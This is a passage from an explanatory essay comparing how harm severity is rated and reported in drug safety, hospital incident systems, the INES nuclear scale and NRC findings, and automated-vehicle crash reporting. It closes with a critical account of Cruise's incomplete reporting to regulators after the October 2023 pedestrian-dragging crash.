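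The weakness of this test is that the company writes the document. Once it adds a reaction, later cases of that reaction no longer need an urgent report, although a clinically important rise in their frequency may. For marketed drugs, the company compares the reaction with the product's official labelling. Under the European guideline, a company that is unsure whether a reaction is expected must treat it as unexpected. It must do the same when a patient dies of a labelled reaction, unless the label specifically warns that the reaction may be fatal.

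### How far nurses, doctors and pharmacists agree

Researchers have tested the hospital scales by giving many people the same written cases. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of MEDMARX, a system for recording medication errors, sorted 27 scenarios into NCC MERP categories. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. Participants were randomly assigned the index alone, a paper flow chart or a computerised one, and none of these produced better agreement than the others. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74, which suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring categories. But the evidence for this gain is weak, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.41 to 0.81 and 0.56 to 0.90). The participants had also volunteered from among 550 people the researchers contacted, so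 they may have cared more about classification than most.

Agreement on AHRQ's scale was somewhat lower among people who handle incident reports for a living. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in rating patient safety* (2015) covers two surveys of hospital quality, risk and safety managers. The first went to 921 managers and the second, on a revised version of the scale, to 13,280, though not all of them replied. Kappa was 0.51 on the old version and 0.47 on the new one. With either version, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same level in three of the nine scenarios. On the old version, they had trouble telling "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm". On the new one, they had trouble telling moderate harm from the levels on either side of it, so the rewording mainly changed which levels they confused. More experienced raters reached a kappa of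 0.58 on the new version.

Staff nurses, who often write the original report, may agree less. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues had inpatient nurses at an American cancer centre score ten scenarios on two versions of AHRQ's scale. The scores were so inconsistent that the researchers doubted whether the centre's reporting system showed the true severity of harm.

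Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, found a kappa of only 0.21 among 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals. These are the numbers of nurses who chose each level in three of the nine scenarios, with two kinds of near miss combined:

| Scenario | Near miss | No harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Sentinel event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
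| Medication given at the wrong time | 64 | 91 | 107 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Mislabelled specimen | 3 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 66 | 103 |
| Surgery on the wrong site | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 72 | 203 |

Two nurses picked at random would have agreed on how to rate the mislabelled specimen only a third of the time. The harm from a wrong label depends on what happens next, such as whether a surgeon operates on the wrong patient because of it. Some nurses may have rated the harm that could follow, while others rated the harm that had already occurred.

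Lee and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a lack of education in assessing harm. Nearly all the nurses had received safety training, but only 14% had discussed cases as part of it. The questionnaire may also have caused some of the disagreement, because it combined AHRQ's labels with definitions based on NCC MERP's. It defined "mild harm" as an error after which the patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it. NCC MERP puts such errors in category D, which it counts as no harm. Two nurses could therefore follow the instructions and still answer differently if one went by the label and the other by the definition. The questionnaire also defined "sentinel event" by the patient's death, but hospitals commonly use the term for wrong-site surgery whether or not the patient dies.

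Training does not remove the disagreement. Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, trained nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists in AHRQ's scale and had each rate the same 400 cases. Kappa was again 0.51. They calculated kappa on the assumption that guesses would fall equally often on each of the five levels, so chance agreement is 20% and a kappa of 0.51 means that about 61% of paired ratings matched. The raters agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm. They agreed well on infections and poorly on medication cases, the same type as the insulin overdose.

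These figures understate how reliable single ratings are for some purposes, because kappa here counts a one-level difference as complete disagreement. Anatchkova and colleagues also found that most of the variation in ratings came from real differences between cases, and much less from differences in how strict the raters were. They projected a reliability of 0.85 out of 1 with more than two raters per case. In *Measuring Harm in Health Care* (2017), Walsh, Harik and colleagues estimated that a single rater would put about 5% of reviews for severe harm in the wrong category, and that a second reviewer would greatly improve reliability. They also found that two pharmacists were as precise as three physicians. A hospital that cannot have two people read every report could therefore reserve the second reading for cases near an important boundary between harm categories.

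Chance agreement was much higher in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, which compares the judgements of general practitioners (GPs) who reviewed prisoners' records for avoidable harm. The GPs agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 92%, which is what one would expect if each GP found no avoidable harm in roughly 96% of cases. Nearly all the agreement was on records in which neither GP found avoidable harm.

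The GPs agreed with the study's own team on only 69% of 335 cases in a separate comparison, where kappa was higher, at 0.37. The GPs often saw harm where the team saw substandard care that had hurt nobody. They disagreed about what to rate, so adding or removing severity levels would not resolve the disagreement.

### Harm that never gets a rating

In all these studies, somebody had already picked out the cases, but on a ward, staff first have to recognise that there is something to report. For its 2012 review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) asked hospital administrators why their systems had captured only 14% of harm events. They said staff had not perceived 61% of all harm events, or about seven in ten of the missed ones, as reportable. Staff usually reported events like the remaining 25%, but had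 not done so this time.

In the later review, hospitals missed 49% of the 266 events, and the auditors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare. Only 94 events (35%) were definitely in a hospital's systems, so the true share captured was between 35% and 51%. Most of those 94 were found through medical record reviews or real-time monitoring. The auditors had enough information to tell what hospitals did about 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11. Some hospitals said they had not investigated because the harm was a known complication of treatment. Expected drug reactions are left out of urgent reports for much the same reason.

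HHS OIG asked two federal agencies to align the definitions of harm and create a common classification. Both agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the work as not done. Better definitions would help with ambiguous cases, but some clear cases of harm also go unreported. A September 2025 HHS OIG study found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital.

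The national collection in AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard* held 3,766,017 events by the end of 2025. Like the pilots' reports to NASA, these reports are voluntary, so they cannot show how common any kind of harm is.

Patients can supply some of what staff leave out. A nurse can count how often a patient vomits after chemotherapy but learns about tiredness or pain only by asking, and a patient who has gone home may be the only person who knows that a symptom lasted for months. *Getting the whole story* compared patients' complaints with staff reports of unsafe care. In a sample of 127 events, patients described 108 and staff reported 60. Only 41 events appeared in both, so staff reported fewer than four in ten of the events that patients described. The researchers drew the sample from complaints, which favours the patients' side, but staff also reported 19 events that patients had not raised.

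Patients who report an event do not usually decide its harm level. In that study, the researchers graded the harm themselves, and two of them reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 on the patients' accounts, a measure that gives partial credit for near agreement. Drug regulators give patients more influence over whether a case counts. The EMA guideline accepts reports from patients, carers, friends and relatives as well as from health professionals. If one of them volunteers that somebody became ill after taking a drug, the company must treat the event as a suspected reaction, even if the person said nothing about the cause. The company still needs an identifiable patient and reporter, a suspect drug and an event before it can submit the case.

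### Stopping the company from overruling the doctor

In a drug trial, the investigator is the doctor who runs the study at a hospital and sees the patients. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, runs the whole trial. If a patient's liver begins to fail, the investigator may suspect the drug while the sponsor blames alcohol.

Under the FDA guideline, a case counts as a drug reaction if either the reporting health professional or the sponsor has reasonable grounds to suspect that the drug caused it, even if the other disagrees. The sponsor can therefore add a case that the investigator dismissed, but cannot remove one that the investigator suspects.

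This arrangement accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed reactions. Suppose the investigator and the sponsor each overlook 20% of real reactions and each wrongly suspect the drug in 10% of unrelated illnesses. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only 4% of real reactions, but at least one will suspect the drug in 19% of unrelated illnesses. The benefit shrinks if they tend to overlook the same reactions, for instance because the sponsor has told all its investigators that the drug rarely harms the liver. In Europe's aviation system, by contrast, the authority can raise or lower an airline's score, which corrects both understatement and exaggeration, but only when the authority notices them.

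The rule's wording covers only causality. A sponsor that accepts the investigator's suspicion may still conclude that the reaction was not serious or that its own document already listed it. Either conclusion is enough to avoid an urgent report.

### Raters who do not know the treatment

Another safeguard in trials is to withhold information from the rater. In a trial of a heart drug, the main result may be the number of heart attacks in each group, but it is not always obvious whether a patient with chest pain had one. Sponsors often appoint a committee of specialists to decide. The committee applies the same written criteria to every case, using medical records that do not reveal which treatment the patient received.

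The sponsor normally pays the committee's members, so they lack the financial independence that NASA requires of its software checkers. But members do not know which patients received the drug, so a member who wanted to favour it would not know which heart attacks to reject. This protection is incomplete, because a side effect can reveal which treatment a patient received and because the committee can judge only the cases that hospitals send it.

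Urgent safety reports conflict with keeping treatments hidden, because a regulator needs to know whether a patient who suddenly fell ill was taking the new drug. The FDA guideline recommends that the sponsor look up the treatment for that patient alone and, where possible, keep it from the people who will analyse the results. This does not work well when the trial measures death or another serious outcome, because the sponsor would gradually learn the treatment of every patient who had that outcome. The sponsor may then agree with regulators beforehand to treat such events as part of the disease and leave them out of urgent reporting.

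A hospital can copy only part of this. It could hide the nurse's name and the ward, but anyone assessing the insulin overdose has to know that the drug was insulin. The hospital could also have one person judge the care without knowing the outcome and another judge the harm, which would separate the two questions that the prison reviewers tended to mix.

### When a company or a program chooses the category

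Neither safeguard helps much if a company alone picks the category. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which regulates drugs and devices. The manufacturer selects the type of event and writes a narrative of what happened, and the two may not match. Suppose an infusion pump stops, the patient dies, and the manufacturer believes the underlying illness was the cause. An employee could describe the death truthfully in the narrative and still select "malfunction". Anyone who read the report would learn of the death, but an analyst who searched the database for deaths would not find it. Under a rule like the one for drug trials, the case would still count as a death if the doctor suspected the pump.

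AI devices make the choice harder. If software that reads scans misses a small tumour, the patient is no worse off that day, and a rater who follows AHRQ's wording could record "no harm" because none was evident. Two years later, the same rater might record severe harm or death. The manufacturer may also deny that the software malfunctioned, since software specified to find 95% of tumours is expected to miss one in twenty. If a radiologist also missed the tumour on the same scan, it is unclear whether the software contributed to the harm.

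Researchers have also trained text classifiers to assign harm scores to patient-safety reports from an American health system, hoping to save time and reduce human bias. Such a classifier gives the same report the same score every time, and no group of nurses in these studies was that consistent. However, it learns from scores that people assigned. If nurses habitually record a patient's extra night in hospital as "no harm", a classifier trained on their scores will make the same mistake. It also can use only the text of the report, whereas a nurse who is unsure can go and look at the patient.

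## How countries rate their own nuclear events

Countries rate their own nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), and no international authority can overrule a country that plays down an accident. A health regulator, by contrast, can challenge a hospital or a drug company that plays down harm. Some researchers would like to imitate INES for AI incidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, worked with the OECD's nuclear agency to convene the experts who drew up the scale in 1990. They wanted news of a nuclear event to mean the same thing in every country. Almost 80 states have appointed a national officer for the scale, according to the European Nuclear Society.

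The American nuclear regulator also runs a separate system for power plants. It gives each safety failing a colour based on how much the failing raised the probability of damage to the reactor core, and the colour affects how closely inspectors watch the plant afterwards.

### Seven levels and three criteria

The IAEA's *INES: The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out the rules. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The designers meant each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The table gives one way an event can reach each level.

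| Level | Name | One way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | A release of more than about 50,000 terabecquerels |
| 6 | Serious accident | A release of about 5,000 to 50,000 terabecquerels |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | A release of about 500 to 5,000 terabecquerels |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One person dies from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | A worker receives more than ten times the legal annual dose |
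| 2 | Incident | A member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts, a measure of dose |
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public receives more than the legal annual dose |
| 0 | Below scale | The event has no safety significance |

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. Because some substances do more damage than others, raters convert every release into the equivalent amount of iodine-131. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000.

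The rater checks each event against three criteria and keeps the highest result. The first is the effect on people and the environment. For small events, this rating depends on the dose and how many people received it. One death from radiation is level 4, for example, and four deaths are level 5. For large accidents, raters mainly use the size of the release, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even when the plant has failed badly. This avoids a problem with the hospital scales, where treatment can change the rating.

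The second criterion covers barriers and controls inside the plant, and applies only to sites that handle large amounts of radioactive material. A reactor core can melt while the containment building holds in nearly all the radioactive material, so a scale that counted only harm outside the site would miss the accident. The highest rating possible under this criterion is level 5, the rating of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

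The third criterion is defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause an accident. It lets a rater grade an event in which no radioactive material escaped and nobody was hurt. For a reactor in operation, the rater considers how much of the safety equipment had failed, whether anything happened that required that equipment, and if not, how likely that was. A broken backup generator is worse if the outside power supply also fails before it is repaired. For most other nuclear sites, the rater counts the independent layers of protection that remained. The rater can raise the rating by one level if, for example, a single cause disabled several systems or the event revealed a poor safety culture.

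The IAEA explains that without this criterion, every near miss would be rated level 0. But the criterion cannot raise an event above level 3, and the limit is lower for small radiation sources. A reactor that loses all its cooling and is saved by luck therefore gets a lower rating than an industrial accident in which radiation kills one worker. Under Europe's aviation score, by contrast, a near collision can rate higher than an accident that has already happened.

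INES does not cover military events, deliberate attacks or harm to patients from their own radiation treatment. It also excludes harm unrelated to radiation, so if a worker at a nuclear plant falls from a ladder and dies, the death gets no rating.

### Who chooses the level

The country where a nuclear event happens is responsible for rating it. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) leaves each government to decide who rates events and who approves the ratings. It asks for raters who know the plant, practise regularly and have the public's trust, but acknowledges that these requirements can conflict. For example, the plant's operator may know the most about an event but lack the public's trust.

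France resolves this much as European aviation does. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, said in 2005 that operators reported each significant event within 24 hours and proposed a level, and that ASN alone decided the final level.

The IAEA writes the manual, trains raters and runs a website where national officers post events. It asks countries to share any event that is rated level 2 or above or attracts international interest, within 24 hours if possible, but sharing is voluntary. The IAEA passes on the rating a country submits and has no power under the scheme to investigate the event or change the level.

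In its 2014 guide, the IAEA acknowledges that when an operator and a regulator use INES to settle how serious an event was, the operator may feel pressure to rate it too low and the regulator to rate it too high. Some operators have also used INES levels to measure their performance, which gives them another reason to argue for a lower rating. The IAEA complains that people spend a lot of time debating whether an event belongs at level 0 or level 1, even though the message to the public is the same.

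The INES guide tries to keep ratings accurate by making as little as possible depend on them. Under its good practices, neither the duty to report an event nor the action required afterwards depends on the event's rating. The guide also tells governments not to base emergency decisions on the scale. Raters have less reason to distort a rating if they know it will not trigger an inspection or an evacuation. However, the country's reputation is still at stake, and the guide offers no remedy for that.

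### Fukushima, March and April 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut off nearly all power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors lost their cooling. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) rated the accident. NISA was part of the economy ministry, METI, which also promoted nuclear power, so it lacked the independence that Congress gave American air accident investigators in 1974.

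NISA gave four provisional ratings in a month, which the Government of Japan (2011) later reported to the IAEA. The table also includes two ratings that ASN announced from France.

| Date | Rater | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | NISA | 3 | The emergency system could no longer inject water into Units 1 and 2 |
| 12 March | NISA | 4 | An explosion at Unit 1, with radioactive iodine and caesium outside |
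| 14 March | ASN | 5 or 6 | ASN's assessment of data that Japan had provided |
| 15 March | ASN | 6 | Damage to the containment of Unit 2 and a fire near Unit 4's spent fuel pool |
| 18 March | NISA | 5 | Damaged fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3, each rated separately |
| 12 April | NISA | 7 | Two estimates of the total release |

The first rating was out of date almost immediately. NISA chose level 3 after determining at 16:36 that the cooling system had become unusable. Its later analysis suggests that the fuel in Unit 1 was above the water by about 17:00 and began to melt soon afterwards, though nobody could see this at the time.

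Accounts differ on the reason for the second rating. According to the Japanese government's report, NISA chose level 4 because it had determined that more than 0.1% of the radioactive material in the core had escaped. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) attributes the rating to an abnormal rise in radiation at the edge of the site. World Nuclear News' *Battle to stabilise earthquake reactors* puts that reading at 500 microsieverts per hour. Both reasons may be true, but a reading at the edge of the site is much weaker evidence about the state of a core than the government's later wording suggests.

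While Japan kept its rating at level 4, France's nuclear regulator, ASN, rated the accident higher. Its president, André-Claude Lacoste, said on 14 March that it was at least a 5 and perhaps a 6, according to The Jerusalem Post's *French nuclear agency rates Japan accident 5 or 6*. The next day he said it was clearly a 6. Le Quotidien du Médecin gives his reasons as the damaged containment and the fire. Lacoste later recalled, in an interview published by ASN, that his counterparts abroad had treated this assessment as authoritative.

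ASN came closer to the eventual level than NISA did, and sooner. Its rating was based partly on concern about the fuel in Unit 4's pool, but later inspections found that the fuel had survived largely intact. ASN was in France and had to rely on television pictures and whatever information Japan released.

### From 5 to 7 without a new explosion

The last change was the largest, and it came when the plant was recovering. The IAEA reported on 12 April that the situation was still very serious but that electrical power and instruments were beginning to return. What had changed was the evidence. NISA now had an estimate of how much radioactive material had reached the air, and METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) shows the calculation. The estimate was 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137:

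130,000 + (6,100 × 40) = 374,000

NISA rounded this to 370,000, more than seven times the boundary for level 7. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated 630,000 from radiation measurements in the environment.

NISA also began to treat the three reactors as one event on the same day, but this did not cause the higher level. If the three reactors released 370,000 terabecquerels between them, at least one must have released a third of that or more, about 123,000, and would have reached level 7 alone. The rating was lower in March because NISA had rated the damage inside the reactors, and that criterion stops at level 5, so the rating could not go higher until somebody estimated the release.

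The Japanese government admitted that it should have made the final change to Fukushima's rating "more promptly and appropriately". Its earlier caution had some support in the 2009 manual, which said that a provisional rating would probably be based on what had happened so far, even if a large release was still possible. The IAEA's 2014 guide, written with Fukushima in mind, instead bases the provisional rating on the best judgement of the final outcome.

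The guide also reviews what Japan could have known. In the first days, the loss of cooling meant the event was at least level 3, but there was no reliable information about melted fuel or the size of the release, so the honest rating was "between Levels 3 and 7". The IAEA suggests that a country in that position should say "at least level 3", and then "at least level 5" once it knows that a core has melted. Such a minimum would have been less reassuring than a rating of 4, but Japan would not have had to withdraw it later.

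### The case against the scale

One complaint about INES is that it is coarse, especially at the top. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both at level 7, although METI put the Chernobyl release at 5.2 million terabecquerels, eight to fourteen times the two Japanese estimates for Fukushima. If the IAEA had continued the scale upwards in the same steps, level 8 would begin at 500,000 terabecquerels and level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would just reach level 9, while Fukushima would be a 7 on NISA's estimate and an 8 on the commission's.

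By June NISA had raised its figures to 160,000 terabecquerels of iodine and 15,000 of caesium, equivalent to 760,000 terabecquerels of iodine in total. This was double its earlier estimate, but the rating didn't change because it was already at the highest level.

The geophysicist David Smythe proposed in 2011 that an accident should instead have a magnitude, as earthquakes do, calculated from its radioactive release and with no upper limit. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette later compared INES levels with the financial cost of nuclear accidents and the radiation they released. They found the levels inconsistent, and many events had no published level.

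The other complaint is that governments rate their own nuclear events. Fukushima suggests that this can bias ratings, but doesn't prove it. Japan's regulator, NISA, stayed at level 4 for almost a week while a foreign regulator using Japanese data rated the accident level 6. NISA may have been protecting a national industry, or it may have been overworked and reluctant to announce a level it could not yet support.

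The IAEA answers such complaints by saying that INES is a communication tool, meant to help the public and the media understand an event. The manual warns against using it to compare the safety of plants, companies or countries. Such comparisons would mean little, because few serious events occur in any year and countries differ in which minor ones they publish.

Describing INES as a communication tool is a good answer to anyone who wants to use its levels as research data. It is less convincing for Fukushima, where the scale did not communicate well. Newspaper readers learned in April 2011 that the accident was now level 7, like Chernobyl, and METI had to add in the second paragraph of its announcement that the release was only about a tenth as large. The description also doesn't settle who should assign the rating, since the public has as much reason as researchers to want a rater without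 a stake in the result.

### Colours for American power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses INES to describe events to the public, but it uses the Significance Determination Process, introduced in 2000, to decide what to do about a badly run plant. The process gives a colour rating to each "finding", which is a failing by the company that runs the plant. If a storm cuts the power and the staff do everything correctly, there is no finding to rate, however close the plant came to an accident.

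For most findings about reactor safety, the colour depends on how much the failing added to the yearly probability of core damage:

| Colour | Added probability of core damage in a year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than one in a million |
| White | Between one in a million and one in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 |
| Red | More than one in 10,000 |

Suppose one of a plant's two backup diesel generators fails a routine test, 30 days after passing the previous one. An inspector finds that a mechanic fitted a part wrongly just after the earlier test, which makes the failure the company's fault. NRC analysts then estimate the yearly probability of core damage, using a computer model of the plant that combines the probabilities of equipment failures, power cuts and human errors. In this example, the estimate is 20 in a million with both generators working and 220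 in a million with only one.

The missing generator therefore adds 200 in a million over a full year. It was out of action for 30 days:

200 × 30/365 = 16 in a million

That is more than one in 100,000, so the finding is yellow.

The company might reply that the part held at first and came loose later, on an unknown day. In such cases, NRC analysts normally count half the time since the last successful test. Counting fifteen days lowers the figure to 8 in a million, which makes the finding white. The company might add that its staff could have connected a portable generator in time. If the NRC accepts that they would have succeeded half the time, the figure falls to 4 in a million, which is still white. To reach green, the company would have to show that its staff would have succeeded almost nine times in ten.

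These are judgements about things that did not happen, as are those about the later barriers in Europe's aviation score. The NRC's numbers are more detailed, but no one can check them against an outcome because the power never failed in this example.

### Contesting a colour

The company has good reason to argue for a lower rating. A green finding leads to little beyond the normal inspections if the company corrects the problem. A white finding leads to an extra inspection, which the NRC bills by the hour, and a yellow or red finding leads to more. Several serious findings can put a plant under much closer supervision.

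If a panel of NRC officials thinks that a finding is white or worse, the agency sends the company a preliminary colour and explains its reasoning. The company can answer in writing or ask for a conference, which the public can usually attend. The NRC then sets the final colour. Only a company that answered or attended can appeal. It has 30 days to do so, and only on narrow grounds, such as that the NRC departed from its own guidance or overlooked equipment that was in place. NRC officials make the decision at every stage, including the appeal.

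The final colour can differ from the preliminary one. In March 2013 a temporary lifting rig collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors, and dropped a generator component weighing more than 500 tons. The accident killed one worker and injured others. It also cut the outside power to one reactor and caused the other to shut down automatically. The NRC's preliminary colours were red for the first reactor and yellow for the second. After the operator, Entergy, presented its own analysis at a conference, the NRC lowered the first finding to yellow and left the second unchanged.

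The worker's death did not affect either colour, because the process measures risk to the reactor core. The death would not have counted towards an INES rating either. Workplace safety inspectors dealt with it separately.

The final colours came in June 2014, almost fifteen months after the collapse. INES ratings have to come much faster, because the IAEA wants a provisional level within a day or so, while people are still asking whether they are in danger. Inspection findings can take longer, and they need finer distinctions. The diesel generator in the example would probably be at level 0 or 1 on INES, and the IAEA tells countries not to waste time deciding between those two levels, but the company and the NRC could spend months deciding whether it is white or yellow.

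## How operators of automated vehicles report crashes

When an automated vehicle crashes in the United States, the company that made or operates it chooses the injury level, and the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes that choice as submitted. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, NRC officials choose the colour of a finding and the company can only dispute it. NHTSA's reporting rules, known as the Standing General Order and first issued in 2021, bind only the manufacturers and operators named in them.

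### Which crashes a company must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. An automated driving system does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. The order covers a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back just before the impact.

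A company has five calendar days to report a crash if:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user";
- an air bag deployed; or
- a vehicle had to be towed away (only if an automated driving system was involved).

Companies must include less serious crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems in a monthly report if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. They must also report crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. The exempt crashes are therefore mostly those in which another driver bumps into a robotaxi, but they can include injuries. If a car bumps a robotaxi from behind, causing $600 of damage and leaving the passenger with a sore neck, the company does not have to report the crash unless the passenger goes to hospital.

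The reporting deadline starts when the company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the claim. Drug companies have a similar duty when a patient's relative suspects a reaction to a drug.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the rules. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, even if they had learned nothing new. They now have five days to report and send an update only when they receive materially new or different information. NHTSA also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless their information differs. Its chief counsel said the aim was to let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous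 vehicle regulations* (2025). The amended order runs until April 2028.

### The company's injury field and the police scale

American police officers usually rate crash injuries on a five-letter scale called KABCO:

| Code | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| K | Fatal injury | Death within 30 days of the crash |
| A | Suspected serious injury | A broken limb, a crush injury or paralysis |
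| B | Suspected minor injury | Bruises or small cuts |
| C | Possible injury | Pain or a limp, with nothing visible |
| O | No apparent injury | None |

In 2023, companies reporting crashes to NHTSA chose an injury severity from fatality, serious, moderate, minor, no injuries reported and unknown. NHTSA's order defines 21 terms, but it doesn't define any of these levels. "Moderate" also has no equivalent on the police scale. An officer would give a broken arm an A, while a company could reasonably call it moderate. Someone who compared "serious" injuries in company reports with A injuries in police reports might therefore conclude that robotaxis injure people less severely than human drivers do, when part of the difference came from the labels.

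The police and the company also have different information about a crash. A police officer can talk to the injured person but may miss internal bleeding, and may not attend a minor crash at all. The company may have video from several cameras, but it often has nobody with medical training at the scene.

NHTSA asks for the highest severity "alleged", so a company should not lower the level merely because it doubts the injured person's account. If the company later learns that the injury was worse than it reported, it must update its five-day report. But it has no duty to find out, according to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. If a pedestrian dies in hospital two weeks later and nobody tells the company, the published record can still show a serious injury.

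NHTSA adds five fields to each published record, including an identification number and a submission date, but no severity rating of its own. European aviation authorities, by contrast, must review and endorse an airline's risk score.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (six metres).

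The taxi moved a second time because the crash had been misclassified. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi's software treated the collision as a side impact. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, the company's remote assistance operation labeled it a "minor collision", for which pulling over was the permitted response. Clearing the lane makes sense after a scraped door, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. A severity rating made within seconds, with nobody to check it, therefore contributed to the harm.

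These notes appear in an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The investigation also found that by 11:30 p.m. Cruise's staff had raised the crash from "Sev-1" to the more severe "Sev-0" on the company's internal scale and had begun paging up to 200 more employees.

The next day, engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", or extremely rare event. He had some grounds for this, since it was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but the next such crash, however unlikely, could have been just as severe. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars about a month later, as Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated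 Press.

### What the recordings showed and what Cruise said

Within hours, Cruise had enough recorded evidence to know that the taxi had dragged the woman. The table compares that evidence with what the company told others on 3 October.

| Time | Recorded evidence | What Cruise told others |
|---|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | A 14-second video that does not include the dragging | Staff drafted a line for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" |
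| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video became available, but staff received no alert until 6:28 a.m. | |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director worked out from vehicle data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues | |
| 10:30 a.m. | The full video, which stalled and cut out during a call with NHTSA | A summary of the crash without the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA received the full video | |
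| 2:37 p.m. | | The one-day report to NHTSA, without the dragging |

The line for reporters was an honest mistake when staff wrote it, but by about 7 a.m. senior managers had discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the company's public statement. Press staff kept giving reporters the same line into the afternoon. They mainly wanted to correct early news stories that blamed the taxi for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan.

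Cruise's approach was to play the video for officials and let it "speak for itself". The full video had no sound and nine camera views, one of which showed the dragging. The government affairs executive who helped show it to the San Francisco mayor's office said she noticed the car move again but not the dragging. In the call with NHTSA, the engineering director had connection problems and, according to at least two participants, paused the video after the first impact and never restarted it. Before the call, a company lawyer had described the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team had prepared an answer in case officials asked about it, but none of them did, and Cruise did not raise it.

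The written report was worse, because NHTSA explicitly asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. The person who fills in the form may know much less than others at the company. The paralegal who drafted this report said he did not know about the dragging, although more than 100 colleagues had heard about it by then. The same lawyer and a communications director had to approve the text. Staff changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed whether to mention the dragging. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for news of the crash and the woman's condition. An employee who dealt with the police replied that he had none, and the paralegal wrote that there were no updates.

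Some Cruise employees argued that the narrative only had to describe the collision itself, and that sending NHTSA the full video before the report showed that the company was not hiding anything. The second point is a reasonable argument about intent, but the report was still incomplete, and anyone who later relied on the written record would not have learned about the dragging.

An accurate injury level would not have exposed the omission either, because "Serious" would have been correct whether the Nissan caused all the woman's injuries or the taxi made them much worse. The taxi's part in the harm belonged in the narrative, one of three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

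### How the omission came to light

NHTSA found the dragging by watching the video. On 13 October one of its officials told Cruise that the company had not mentioned it during the call, and three days later the agency opened an investigation. The public had learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a San Francisco politician, Aaron Peskin.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that the video Cruise played for it on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played the full video. A check of the presenter's computer did not settle the question, but Quinn Emanuel thought it likely that Cruise had played the full video and that connection problems had kept officials from seeing the dragging. Unlike the DMV, NHTSA had its own copy and could check Cruise's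 account within days.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM had urged it to. The fines came the following year:

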